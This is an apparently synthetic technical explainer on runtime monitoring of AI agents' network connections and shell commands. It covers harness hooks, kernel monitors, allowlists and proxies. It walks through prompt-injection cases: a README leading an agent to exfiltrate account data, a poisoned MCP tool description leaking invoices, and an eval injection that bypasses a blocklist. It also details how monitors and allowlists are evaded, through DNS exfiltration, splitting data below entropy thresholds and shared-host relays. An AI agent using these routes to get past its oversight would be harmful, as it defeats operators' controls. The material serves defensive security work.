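# Runtime signals for blocking unexpected outbound connections and abnormal commands in AI agent systems

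## How an agent's actions become observable events

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. Runtime monitoring means watching those actions on the machine as they happen and stopping some of them. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, where administrators have long watched servers for unusual programs and network connections. Normal and malicious activity are harder to tell apart in agents, because an agent's job involves running commands and opening connections, and a hijacked agent does the same, often with the same programs.

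The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes its structured requests, known as tool calls, to tools and returns the results. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) describes a coding agent's work as a loop. The harness assembles instructions, files, history and tool definitions for the model to read. The model plans an action, and the harness authorises the request and either executes it or routes it elsewhere. The result then joins the context for the next turn. Shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the operating system which programs to run, make up more than 45% of all tool calls in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents with real users.

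Attackers usually hijack agents through prompt injection. They place text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) traces the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack on an agent told to download and build a C program. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server, using a command disguised as a build step. Legitimate builds also fetch pages, read files and open connections. Even without an attacker, an agent can do damage by pursuing a harmless request in a way its user never intended.

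### One package install, from text to connection

Suppose a user asks for a small web server. To build it with Express, a JavaScript library, the model writes a shell tool call with the command `npm install express` (npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript). The call is still only text, so blocking it now leaves nothing to undo. The harness can log the whole call next to the user's instruction, which makes this the easiest point at which to compare the agent's action with the user's request.

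The harness then decides whether to go ahead. Many harnesses let users attach hooks here, which *YUL* (2026) defines as the user's own commands, run at fixed points in the loop without depending on the model to run them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the PreToolUse hook receives the tool's name and the full command before anything runs. It can allow the call, deny it, refer it to a person, or defer it so that the program that launched the agent can collect an answer. If several hooks disagree, a denial wins. The PostToolUse hook also receives the result, which makes it useful for logging but not for prevention, because the command has already run.

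After the harness approves a command, the command goes to the shell, still as text. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that all eight production coding agents it studied work this way. The shell then interprets the text itself by splitting it into words, filling in variables and connecting programs to one another. The harness has therefore approved its own interpretation of the command, which matches the shell's for `npm install express` but may differ for other commands.

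Next the shell starts npm through system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, fork copies the running process and execve loads a new program into the copy. A monitor in the kernel can record both calls, including the new program's path and arguments, and it can refuse the execve. Such monitors commonly use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel. The monitor also records each process's parent to build a process tree, which here runs from the harness to the shell to Node, the JavaScript runtime that executes npm. A hook in the harness receives none of this information. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot see or control a subprocess once it has started.

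To fetch the package, npm needs the numeric address for `registry.npmjs.org`, so it sends a query to a name server. The server can log the name and refuse the query. Because the query leaves the machine, an attacker can send out stolen data by writing it into the name being looked up. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated trusted servers for this reason.

Then npm issues the connect system call with an IP address and a port number. The kernel or a firewall can still refuse the connection. The record of the call contains the IP address but not the hostname, so you have to match the address to the earlier lookup to tell that the destination was the npm registry. Once the connection is open, encryption hides the content. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents at runtime, lists encrypted network traffic as something a kernel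 monitor cannot inspect without extra decryption. Zheng and colleagues instead capture the unencrypted data by attaching probes to the encryption library's read and write functions, which lets them recover the conversation between the harness and the model.

After downloading a package, npm may also run install scripts that the package contains. It ran them automatically for years, until npm v12 made them opt-in in July 2026 (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). If a user has allowed the scripts or still has an older npm, one approved command can start a compiler, another shell or a second download from a different source. Each of these adds a new branch to the process tree, which gives a kernel monitor another chance to stop it, but the harness log still shows only `npm install express`.

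### Three conditions for blocking

A runtime signal is any event or pattern of events, observed while an agent runs, that bears on whether the agent's action is legitimate. The install above produces dozens of these signals. Very few signals justify stopping an agent automatically. Those that do, called blockable signals, have to meet three conditions.

To prevent harm, a monitor must receive the signal before the harm occurs, but it can react to a system call in time and still fail to prevent it. *Enforcement*, part of the documentation for the eBPF security tool Tetragon, distinguishes two responses. The tool can override the system call's return value, so that the operation never executes and the program gets an error, or it can kill the process. Killing the process during a write does not guarantee that the data stays out of the file, so the documentation advises combining the two responses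 when the operation must not complete. How early the signal must arrive also depends on the harm. Refusing a connection prevents exfiltration (sending data to someone who should not have it) over that connection, whereas acting on a count of bytes already sent can only limit the loss.

Monitoring also requires attributing each event to the agent. On a developer's laptop, the developer may be running `npm install` too. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that kernel records carry no tool or session identity and include unrelated processes. The main remedy is the process tree. Zheng and colleagues discard every event that does not come from the agent or its descendants. They then link the remaining events to particular model responses by timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and by searching the arguments of later system calls for filenames, addresses and commands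 from the response. The timing link is presumably weak for slow operations. A build that runs for ten minutes opens connections long after the window has closed, leaving only ancestry and matching arguments. Ancestry can also fail, because an agent can hand a job to the system's scheduler, which runs it outside the tree.

Observing an agent's action also doesn't reveal why the agent took it. At the level of system calls, an agent writing a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent writing malware look alike. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* concludes that a kernel monitor can enforce fixed prohibitions on addresses, files and system calls, but cannot evaluate whether an action fits the user's intent.

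The last condition is that legitimate work seldom produces the signal. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a shell and set them office tasks in a simulated software company. The median task took about 13 tool calls. A check with a 1% false-positive rate flags one harmless call in a hundred. If its errors are independent, it interrupts about 12% of harmless tasks of that length (1 − 0.99¹³). To interrupt only 1% of them, it needs a false-positive rate of roughly 0.08%, or about one harmless call in 1,300. Real errors cluster, so these numbers are only a guide, but a detector that would score very well in a paper can still interrupt too much legitimate work to be tolerable in practice.

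### What to do with a signal, and what happens when the check breaks

Blocking is the most demanding use of a signal. A system can also record an event, which requires no judgement at the time and helps with later investigation. It can alert someone while the agent continues, and the alert can be useful even if it arrives late. Or it can pause the action and ask a person whether to allow it. Like blocking, asking requires an early signal, but it can tolerate more false positives because the person can allow harmless actions.

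People will tolerate only so many false positives, though. NVIDIA warns of habituation, where developers approve risky actions without reading them, and Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts users passively click through create an illusion of oversight. NVIDIA therefore tries to make approval prompts rare. Its scheme blocks access to certain critical files with no override, lets the agent read and write freely in its own workspace except for configuration files, and permits a short list of other necessary operations. Everything else is denied by default unless a person approves it. Each approval covers only one instance, because NVIDIA considers "allow once, run many" inadequate.

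When a check breaks, it fails open if actions still go ahead and fails closed if they stop. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a policy script is missing from the disk, so the hook reports an error and the command it was supposed to check runs anyway. A timeout normally has the same result. So does a script that exits with code 1 and prints no valid decision, which is an easy mistake to make because 1 is the conventional Unix code for failure, while Claude Code reserves 2 for "block". Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes a command or HTTP hook on tool calls fail closed, and the missing script then stops even a harmless directory listing.

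When a check fails closed, its bugs cause outages, and operators under pressure tend to switch it off. A check that fails open can leave a machine unprotected while everyone believes it is protected. To guard against this second risk in their experiments, Toyoda and colleagues first send an action that the policy must refuse, and start measuring only after it has been refused and the refusal appears in the log. Operators can run the same test in production.

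### Why the normal behaviour of an agent is hard to pin down

A monitor can learn an ordinary server program's normal behavior and flag anything else. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) demonstrated this with sendmail, a mail server. They traced it while it handled 112 test messages chosen to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, and recorded which system calls followed each call within a short sliding window. The trace contained more than 1.5 million calls, but with a window of six, the database of normal pairs had only about 1,500 entries. They estimated that it covered around one in two million of the possible patterns, although sendmail could never have produced many of those. Traces of other programs differed clearly from sendmail's database, with 8.9% mismatches for `ls`, which lists files, and 31.5% for the file-transfer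 program `ftp`.

Forrest and colleagues noted that the privileged programs they monitored have a limited range of behaviour that stays fairly stable over time, and the method relied on this. An agent has no such limited range. Its process tree may contain `ls`, a file transfer, a compiler and a newly written script, so a profile of the whole tree would have to accept much of what the sendmail profile rejected.

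When Mak and colleagues gave agents only a shell, 94.3% of the calls on one benchmark and 96.5% on the other were composed, meaning that they used pipes, command substitution, loops or anything else beyond a single plain command. Exact repeats within a task made up 0.3% and 0.0% of calls, so a list of previously seen command lines would be nearly useless. Agents also draw on many different commands: *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) counts over 720 distinct Linux commands in 11,255 agent runs, though its tasks aim at breadth and a single company's agents would presumably use fewer. A baseline built on one model may not hold for another. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark, one model inspected text with shell utilities while another scripted more of the work.

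Replacing an agent's shell with a fixed catalogue of tools can make its actions somewhat more predictable. In the study by Mak and colleagues, this change raised exact repeats to 16.2% on the software-company tasks. But the agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points lower on those tasks than with the shell alone, which is a large loss to accept for fewer alerts.

### Kinds of evidence about runtime signals

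Different kinds of evidence about which signals work support different conclusions. Design documentation, such as Anthropic's pages on hooks, shows what a product can observe and what its maker intends it to do, but not how often it succeeds.

Controlled tests can establish that a particular failure exists. Li runs each command through a vendor's unmodified checker and separately through a real shell in an isolated container, then looks for commands that the checker allowed but whose effects broke the policy. One such command is enough to show that the checker can fail, but the percentage that get through is much harder to interpret because it depends on which commands the tester chose.

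Coverage measurements show only whether a control had a chance to evaluate an action. Toyoda and colleagues replay 15 fixed actions and compare the control's log with that of an independent kernel sensor. A "checked" action has passed through the control, but the control may still have made the wrong decision about it.

Records from deployed machines are the best source for measuring false positives, because only they show how often real work looks suspicious. They rarely have reliable labels of what was harmful, so they are poor for measuring detection. Incident reports are more useful for that, because they show what attackers and errant agents did against defences in real use, but there are few of them and they omit attacks that went unnoticed.

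## Telling an unexpected outbound connection from a normal one

When npm tries to connect to the package registry, a monitor can compare the destination with an allowlist, the agent's past connections, or the user's task. These comparisons often give different results. An agent using a library for the first time may contact a host that is on the allowlist but does not appear in its past traffic. If the user gives the agent a link to a web page to summarise, the agent may contact a host that is not on the allowlist but is needed for the task.

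### Lists of permitted destinations

An allowlist names the permitted destinations, and under default deny the system blocks all others. GitLab, a code-hosting company, restricts outbound traffic from its Duo agents' sandbox this way. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the agents can by default reach only the local machine, the customer's own GitLab domain and the service that coordinates the agents. If administrators permit it, a project can turn on a much longer list of recommended domains, which covers code hosts, package registries and cloud storage. GitLab leaves this list off by default and warns that these domains could be used to exfiltrate data.

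*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often a long allowlist blocks legitimate connections. The study ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy required all traffic to pass through a proxy (an intermediary server) that permitted 205 developer domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Nobody was attacking the agents, so the refusals were false positives. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records, 500 (24%) included at least one refused connection.

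The network rules alone made only one task impossible, because it required a file available only from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The reference solutions for 36 tasks need the network, and only nine of the 30 domains they contact were on the list. For the other tasks, agents could find equivalent material on a permitted host. For example, they could get R packages from conda-forge when the proxy blocked CRAN, the usual source.

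The network list's effect on task completion is harder to isolate, because the strict policy also made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights alone, and to 65.1% under the full policy. The last 1.8 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the network list, the filesystem rules and some further privilege limits. Successful runs under the full policy also used 26% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than matching unrestricted runs. On two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues repeated 100 times, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because agents built workarounds, such as compiling a blocked tool from source.

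Refusals can also make a normal agent look hijacked. Runs that hit the network limit had 10.5 refusals on average, and one had 171. On a statistics task, agents that couldn't reach CRAN tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an operating-system repository. In a log, that looks much like an attacker probing for a way out. Davidovich and colleagues point out that package installers also retry by default, so even repeated attempts on one host are weak evidence of intent. Their proxy returned only an error code. A message explaining the policy might reduce the retries, but they did not test one.

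Operators usually build a workable allowlist by trial and error. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends that developers start from default deny, read the log of blocked requests and permit the domains their project needs. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents, describes a gentler approach in which policies can log what they would block without blocking it. This lets an operator count false positives before enforcing the policy. However, it leaves the agent unprotected in the meantime, and the operator may mistake malicious traffic from that period for normal traffic and add it to the list.

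### Comparison with past traffic

A learned baseline applies the idea behind the sendmail profile to network traffic and flags connections that differ from earlier ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that does this for small connected devices and automatically cuts them off the network. It flagged 115 of 118 attack windows (97.46%) and 4 of 137 benign ones (2.92%). The benign windows covered about 137 minutes, so there were four false alarms in a little over two hours. That is already a lot of disconnections for devices whose traffic is mostly repetitive, and agents are far less repetitive.

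*IDSForge* (2026) lists the usual weaknesses of detectors that learn a baseline of normal traffic on general networks: the baseline becomes outdated as traffic changes, small variations in benign traffic cause false alarms, and the detectors' decisions are hard to interpret. A baseline learned from a month of an agent's JavaScript work would flag its first Python project, but would miss stolen data sent to a host the agent uses every day. Microsoft recommends using baselines to raise alerts when an agent contacts a new endpoint, which is more realistic than using them to block connections.

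A baseline can also omit the attribute that distinguishes an attack from normal activity. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that checked an agent's operations but ignored the recipient's address. The detector raised false alarms in 41.2% of 4,160 benign sessions across 13 models, in which agents recalled stored facts, such as meeting times, and emailed a status report to their team. An agent leaking its memory to an attacker performs the same operations in the same order, and only the address differs.

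### Rules derived from the task

The user's request can also supply the list. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a language model reads the system prompt and the task before work starts, then lists the domains the task must and must not contact. Nothing the agent reads later goes into these rules, so a prompt injection on a web page cannot change them. *ClawGuard* instructs the model to omit any permission the task does not require and to refer doubtful actions to the user.

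This works well when the user names the destination. *Environment Steering* (2026), which also generates rules from tasks, treats a destination list as sufficient in that case, because private data cannot reach an attacker no matter what the message contains. That assumes the attacker has no account at the named destination, which is doubtful for a site like GitHub. If the task names no website, the system generates no rule for web tools. It is stricter with email and payments and always restricts the recipient, since an agent rarely needs to send anything to a party the task never mentioned.

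Users seldom name the hosts that a coding task needs to contact. A user who asks for a small web server does not mention `registry.npmjs.org`, so the model writing the rules has to infer it. Even a good model is unlikely to foresee that a dependency's install script downloads a compiled file from its maker's own server. Narrow rules will block that download, but rules loose enough to allow it will probably also allow connections to an attacker's server.

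Sometimes the decision to block an action depends on whether somebody approved it, which a fixed list doesn't show. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested this with tool actions in network operations rather than outbound connections. A static allowlist didn't make agents less useful in ordinary benign scenarios, but it blocked all 30 instances of approved high-impact changes. A gate that also checked the details of the approval allowed the valid changes and blocked every mismatched variant in the test.

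Knowing the task can also justify a stricter rule than the general list. In *Avalon-M1*'s example of software-repair tasks in Go, the public Go package server is a normal destination, but it also serves later versions of the repository under repair, including the fix the agent is supposed to find. The policy therefore blocks that repository and its forks before applying the general rule that allows Go packages. Access can also change by phase. Preparation runs under a broad policy, and the system switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. During the switch, it closes every connection opened under the old policy, since an open connection could otherwise bypass the new rules.

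### What a monitor can check about a connection

The host name is usually the best starting point, because a service keeps its name while its numeric addresses change. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) considers address-based rules insufficient for external services. However, the program opening the connection supplies the name, in the web request or at the start of the encrypted handshake, and can supply a misleading one. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) therefore refuses a connection if the name in the handshake belongs to a different host, or if a permitted name resolves to an internal address.

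Addresses are more useful for destinations that an agent should never reach, such as an organisation's private network, because these fall in a few fixed ranges. The port number adds little, because most web traffic uses port 443 and any other traffic can use it too. NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the documentation for its NemoClaw agent sandbox, notes that a rule opening ports 80 and 443 does not limit the traffic to web protocols.

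NemoClaw also checks which program is connecting, and allows a connection only if the program and the destination appear in the same block of the policy. In an example from NVIDIA, the Python installer `pip` can reach the PyPI registry and GitHub's command-line tool can reach GitHub's API, but `pip` cannot reach GitHub's API. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?* explains that the sandbox identifies a program by its path and its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The hash matters because an attacker can rename a file. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system that holds every connection in the kernel until a separate verifier approves it, and reports that renaming a program did not get it past the check.

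Identifying programs by hash has two practical problems. A routine upgrade changes the hash, so the new version may lose its access until someone updates the policy. And when a program is a script, the kernel records the interpreter as the running file. It records npm as Node, for example, so a rule based on that record also permits any JavaScript the agent writes and runs with Node.

The HTTP method and path help separate reading from sending. GET normally retrieves data, while POST and PUT normally send it. NVIDIA lets operators set many destinations to read-only, and NemoClaw's default rule for its own model service permits POST only on particular paths. Some data can still leave under a read-only rule, because a GET request can carry data in its URL. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to read the method and path, which NemoClaw does for its default web destinations.

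Once a proxy can read the request, it can also check it for stolen data. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source proxy with 11 scanning stages. The agent holds the secrets and can reach the network only through the proxy, which holds none. Pipelock looks for 48 patterns of credentials and financial identifiers, first decoding common encodings that could hide them, such as base64. For some patterns, it also verifies a checksum. For instance, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others by the Luhn formula, so checking it removes about 90% of chance matches.

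Pattern matching cannot recognise source code or a customer list as secret. It also gives false positives, because legitimate requests to a service often have to include a credential. Keeping credentials away from the agent reduces these false positives. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, a relay adds the model provider's key after the request has left the agent's environment, so the agent has no reason to send that key.

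Pipelock also measures how random the path and subdomain look, because encoded or encrypted data looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the text taken up by character i. The word "registry" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character, while long hexadecimal strings approach 4 and base64 approaches 6. Many harmless addresses also score high. For example, Git identifies each commit by a long hexadecimal string, and code hosts put these strings in their links. Short text scores low even when it is random. Eight characters cannot exceed 3 bits per character, so an attacker can stay below the threshold by sending the data in small pieces.

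Rate limits and per-domain data budgets slow down an attacker who sends stolen data out in small pieces, and they cap the total amount sent. They are useful against bulk theft, such as copying a whole repository. But a password or access token is only a few dozen characters long, so it fits within any budget that allows useful work. An ordinary upload of a large software image may exceed the same budget.

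Pipelock fails closed, so it blocks requests after a timeout or parsing error, or when the body is too large or uses compression it cannot scan. These choices are sensible for security, but each adds another source of false positives. Help Net Security, like the NVIDIA and GitLab documentation, describes what the product checks but not how often it blocks legitimate work.

### Four connections under one set of rules

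The following rules would suit an agent building the small Express web server from the earlier example. Like NemoClaw's rules, they match on a combination of destination, program and request. The proxy applies the first rule that matches. It checks only traffic leaving the sandbox, so the agent can still test its server locally.

| Rule | Destination | Program | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
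| 1 | Private and link-local addresses, under any name | Any | Any | Refuse without asking |
| 2 | Model provider's API, port 443 | Harness | POST to the inference path | Allow |
| 3 | `registry.npmjs.org`, port 443 | Node | GET | Allow |
| 4 | `github.com`, port 443 | Git | Fetch from the project's repository | Allow |
| 5 | Anything else | Any | Any | Refuse and ask a person |

**Node contacts the package registry.** The agent runs `npm install express`, and Node sends a GET request to `registry.npmjs.org`. Rule 3 allows the request, and the download starts. By default, npm then sends a POST request listing the installed packages to the same registry for a security audit. Rule 3 covers only GET, so rule 5 blocks this legitimate request. The operator can fix this by permitting POST on the audit path.

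**An unexpected program contacts the same registry.** `curl`, a general-purpose transfer program, requests a page from `registry.npmjs.org`. The host and port fit rule 3, but the program does not. The mismatch matters because the registry also accepts uploads, so someone with a publishing token could put stolen files into a public package and download them from anywhere. But an agent might also use `curl` innocently, for example to look up a package's latest version. I expect many false positives from the mismatch alone, so asking a person makes more sense than blocking outright. An upload by an unexpected program is a much stronger reason to block. A hijacked agent could avoid the mismatch by writing its own JavaScript and running it with Node, but the GET restriction would still stop it from publishing.

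When a program in the process tree tries to reach an unknown host such as `files.example.net`, rule 5 blocks the connection. In NVIDIA's NemoClaw, the operator would then see the host, the port and the program. Those details could fit either the theft of a key or an install script fetching a compiled file, so the operator may have to inspect the package to decide. If the operator approves, NemoClaw adds the destination to the policy for the rest of the session. This fits poorly with the advice of NVIDIA's own red team against approvals that cover many later actions. In Gopalakrishna's system, an approval allows one specific connection once and has no effect if it arrives late.

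**A program contacts the cloud metadata address.** On most cloud machines, `169.254.169.254` is a local service that gives the machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials. Rule 1 blocks the connection, even if the agent used a harmless-looking name that resolves to this address. Some cloud software automatically tries the address when looking for credentials, so an attempt does not prove that anyone hijacked the agent. But a coding agent rarely needs the machine's credentials, and blocking the connection does little harm. NVIDIA blocks the metadata range even in NemoClaw's most open setting, and Davidovich and colleagues always denied it too. Of these four connections, this one is the closest to being blockable without further context. An agent that manages cloud resources with the machine's own credentials would need an exception.

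### What a permitted connection can hide

Rules 2 to 4 depend on the proxy being able to decrypt the traffic. Without decryption, it can check the name at the start of the handshake and little else. Programs often reuse an open connection, so even a proxy that reads the first request can miss stolen data sent in a later one. Gopalakrishna addresses this by capturing the text at the agent's encryption library, as Zheng and colleagues do, and holding each piece until a classifier has scored it. In a demonstration, the system allowed a benign request and then refused an exfiltration request on the same connection. It covered three ways in which programs include an encryption library, but an agent that wrote its own encryption would presumably escape it. The classifier was a placeholder, so the demonstration shows that traffic can be checked at this point but doesn't show how accurately real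 traffic would be classified.

An agent restricted to a trusted name server can still send data out in its DNS lookups. Gopalakrishna's system allows lookups only through the cluster's own name server, but an ordinary name server forwards queries about an unfamiliar domain to the server responsible for that domain. If the attacker runs that server, they receive any stolen text contained in the query. To prevent this, the name server has to answer only for permitted names, or the proxy has to check the name before it looks up the address.

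Shared hosting is a bigger problem, because an allowlist usually permits a whole service rather than one customer's part of it. Docker warns users of its agent sandboxes that permitting `github.com` also permits all user content hosted there, and that agents could use the site to exfiltrate data. It adds that domain fronting can let some traffic reach a blocked site through a permitted domain. An attacker may also use a permitted service as a relay.

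The experiments by Davidovich and colleagues show how much a reasonable-looking allowlist can let through. Their proxy blocked Hugging Face, but in their own solution to one task they downloaded identical model files from Amazon's storage service, because the list included `*.amazonaws.com`. For another task, they found copies of the model on GitHub. These downloads were harmless, but anyone can rent Amazon storage, and an agent could upload data to it under the same rule. GitLab's recommended allowlist also includes Amazon storage. Rules that check the URL path can limit access to one repository or storage area, but they require decrypting traffic and more maintenance.

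Even the model provider's API, which the agent cannot work without, is a shared service. *Who Grades the Agent?* points out that providers may offer file storage, web search and code execution through the same API. One run could leave files in a shared account for another to collect, and a search the provider performs never passes through the agent's proxy. By default, the relay in that system forwards only requests for model output.

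Research agents are the hardest to cover with a list of allowed destinations, because they have to open pages that nobody could name beforehand. NemoClaw's Personal setting permits any host on ports 80 and 443 except in a few address ranges, and NVIDIA acknowledges that an agent could then send files or credentials to an arbitrary server without an approval prompt. For sandboxes that need the internet, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a proxy that inspects traffic, along with human approval. Having a person approve every page a research agent opens would be impractical, so it makes more sense to keep private data and credentials out of its sandbox.

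### Data leaving through an approved tool

An attack may use only connections that are normal for the agent. In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack pattern involving an agent that helps a finance team with invoices. The agent checks suppliers' bank details using an outside service that the team has reviewed and approved. It connects to the service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools. Later, someone changes the tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how to use the tool. The new description includes instructions to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the agent's next request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

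An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the new description and includes the invoice summary in an otherwise normal request. The service returns a plausible answer and forwards the summary to the attacker. The agent has used a permitted program to contact a permitted host under the analyst's permissions. An alert for new endpoints might not fire, because the transfer to the attacker happens on the outside service's machines.

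The most useful evidence is in the tool call, which has an extra parameter containing financial records that a bank-detail check does not need. Microsoft recommends inspecting tool call parameters for sensitive data and requiring approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions. That review could stop this attack before the analyst asks the agent anything, if the system does not accept new descriptions automatically.

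### When the sandbox does not start

By default, GitLab's sandbox fails open. It depends on a separate program, Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. If the program is missing, or the job lacks the system privileges to create a sandbox, the agent runs anyway. It can then reach any destination that the underlying machine can reach, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. GitLab puts it bluntly: "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." (A flow is GitLab's name for an agent's automated job.)

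Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. The setting checks for a command called `srt`, but a project that supplies its own machine image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for those projects. Setup scripts are also a risk because they run outside the sandbox, and GitLab's *Security considerations* notes that the access token of the user who started the job is present while they run. A firewall outside the job, which GitLab suggests for jobs that fall back to running unsandboxed, limits the damage in both cases.

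The sandbox can also break legitimate traffic. In June 2026, a change to the default configuration stopped agents from starting in new or uncustomised projects, according to GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026). The sandbox's proxy did not support WebSockets, which keep a two-way web connection open.

Toyoda and colleagues first test an action the policy must refuse. This would catch a missing sandbox but not a proxy that breaks legitimate traffic. Davidovich and colleagues tested for both problems before each run. Their policy had to refuse connections from child processes and connections to raw addresses, and permitted operations had to work. If any required test failed, they discarded the sandbox. A useful test for GitLab's agents would open a WebSocket to the coordinating service and then try to reach a domain that isn't on the allowlist.

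## Telling an abnormal command from a normal one

Most unexpected connections start with a command, so a monitor that blocks the command doesn't need to evaluate the connection. Some abnormal commands arise when software inserts untrusted text into code it is building, and the text runs as instructions. Others are written by the agent and sent to the shell like any other command. A check on shell tool calls can catch commands the agent wrote, but it may miss inserted text, which can run without a shell tool call.

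### Untrusted text in code that software builds

Microsoft (2026) demonstrated a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents, using an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the city set to "Paris". The tool inserts that value into a line of Python, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and passes the line to `eval`, which runs text as code. Through prompt injection, an attacker could make the agent search for a "city" that begins with a closing quotation mark and continues with Python. In the demonstration, one prompt opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, which showed that an attacker could have started other programs too.

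The framework's developers had foreseen this risk and added checks that accepted only lambda expressions, rejected names on a blocklist, such as `exec` and `open`, and removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got around them by starting from an ordinary tuple and climbing through Python's class hierarchy to a class that imports modules, which worked because the blocklist lacked several of the names they needed. The fix permits only certain kinds of expression, certain functions and the lambda's own parameter, and keeps a blocklist only for dangerous attributes. Such a tight allowlist should rarely block legitimate use in a hotel filter, which needs little more than comparisons, but an allowlist for a general-purpose shell would have to be much longer.

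AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface from Microsoft, had a more direct version of the problem in its development code. The code was meant to start an MCP server, but it ran whatever program and arguments the web address specified. It accepted connections only from pages on the same machine, but Microsoft showed that a malicious page opened by a local browsing agent could pass this check. It also skipped the login check. The developers now store the program details on the server and require a login. The vulnerable code was never in a PyPI release, so it affected only people who built the software from its main branch during a limited period.

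A check on shell commands would have had nothing to examine in either attack. The first available signal is the parameter, since a city name should not contain Python code. The next is the new process. Microsoft provides queries that search past records for Semantic Kernel programs that started PowerShell, `curl`, `whoami` and similar tools. Any of these is a strong signal in a hotel finder, but the same query would return mostly normal work for a coding agent, which starts `bash` and `curl` as part of its job.

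A monitor that relies on the process tree can also miss an attack. In the AutoGen demonstration, AutoGen Studio started the calculator, so a monitor that followed only the browsing agent and its descendants would have missed it. An attack using another Semantic Kernel flaw needed no new process at first. The flaw exposed a file-download function to the model, which could then write a script from the agent's sandbox into the Windows Startup folder. The script would run at the next sign-in, so the earliest signal on the host was the path where the script was written.

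### What each part of a command reveals

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for the individual shell commands that an agent writes, and reports the score from 0 to 1 that the checker gives each feature.

The name of the program a command runs is the easiest feature to check, but it is a poor guide to danger because ordinary tasks also use programs that can do damage. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) recorded agents solving tasks adapted from Stack Overflow questions. Of 153,496 action commands, 7.0% used `chmod`, which changes permissions, and 3.0% used `rm`, which deletes files. Action commands exclude those that only inspect things, such as `ls`, so both percentages would be lower as shares of all commands.

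A rule that allows an interpreter by name also allows any code the agent writes and runs with it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, which allowed interpreters such as Python or Node.

Flags can change what a program does. `find` normally lists files, but with `-exec sh` it starts a shell. `tar` unpacks an archive, but with `--to-command` it passes the contents to another program. `chmod +x` makes a file executable, while `chmod +s` can let anyone who runs it use its owner's privileges. CARE has special rules for seven groups of programs like these.

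Agents normally chain several programs together. When Mak and colleagues ran software-company tasks with only a shell, the median call contained four commands, and more than half of calls used a pipe, which feeds one program's output to the next. CARE therefore gives an ordinary pipe a structural score of only 0.05. A pipe into an interpreter scores 1.00 because the interpreter runs whatever it receives as code.

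The usual example of a suspicious command is `curl` piped into `bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. Attackers use this pattern, but so do the installation instructions for many legitimate tools. The command contains the script's address but not its contents, so the checker has to judge the source. An agent can also download the file, make it executable and run it in three separate calls, none of which contains the pipe.

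Command substitution inserts one command's output into another. The checker can't always determine the final text in advance, because part of it doesn't exist until the inner command runs. CARE scores one substitution at 0.30, nested ones at 0.60, and `eval`, which runs assembled text as a command, at 0.90.

Attackers also encode commands or scatter them across variables to hide them, but legitimate quoting can look just as strange. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 56 small tasks involving awkward quotes, dollar signs and line breaks, then ran the same answers through one more layer of shell interpretation, like the one a command passes through on its way to a remote machine. Success fell by 55 to 73 percentage points across eight model configurations. When the models were told about the extra layer in advance, six of the eight configurations recovered 30 to 61 points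 by writing their commands differently. Heavy escaping may therefore mean only that an agent has correctly prepared a command for a remote machine.

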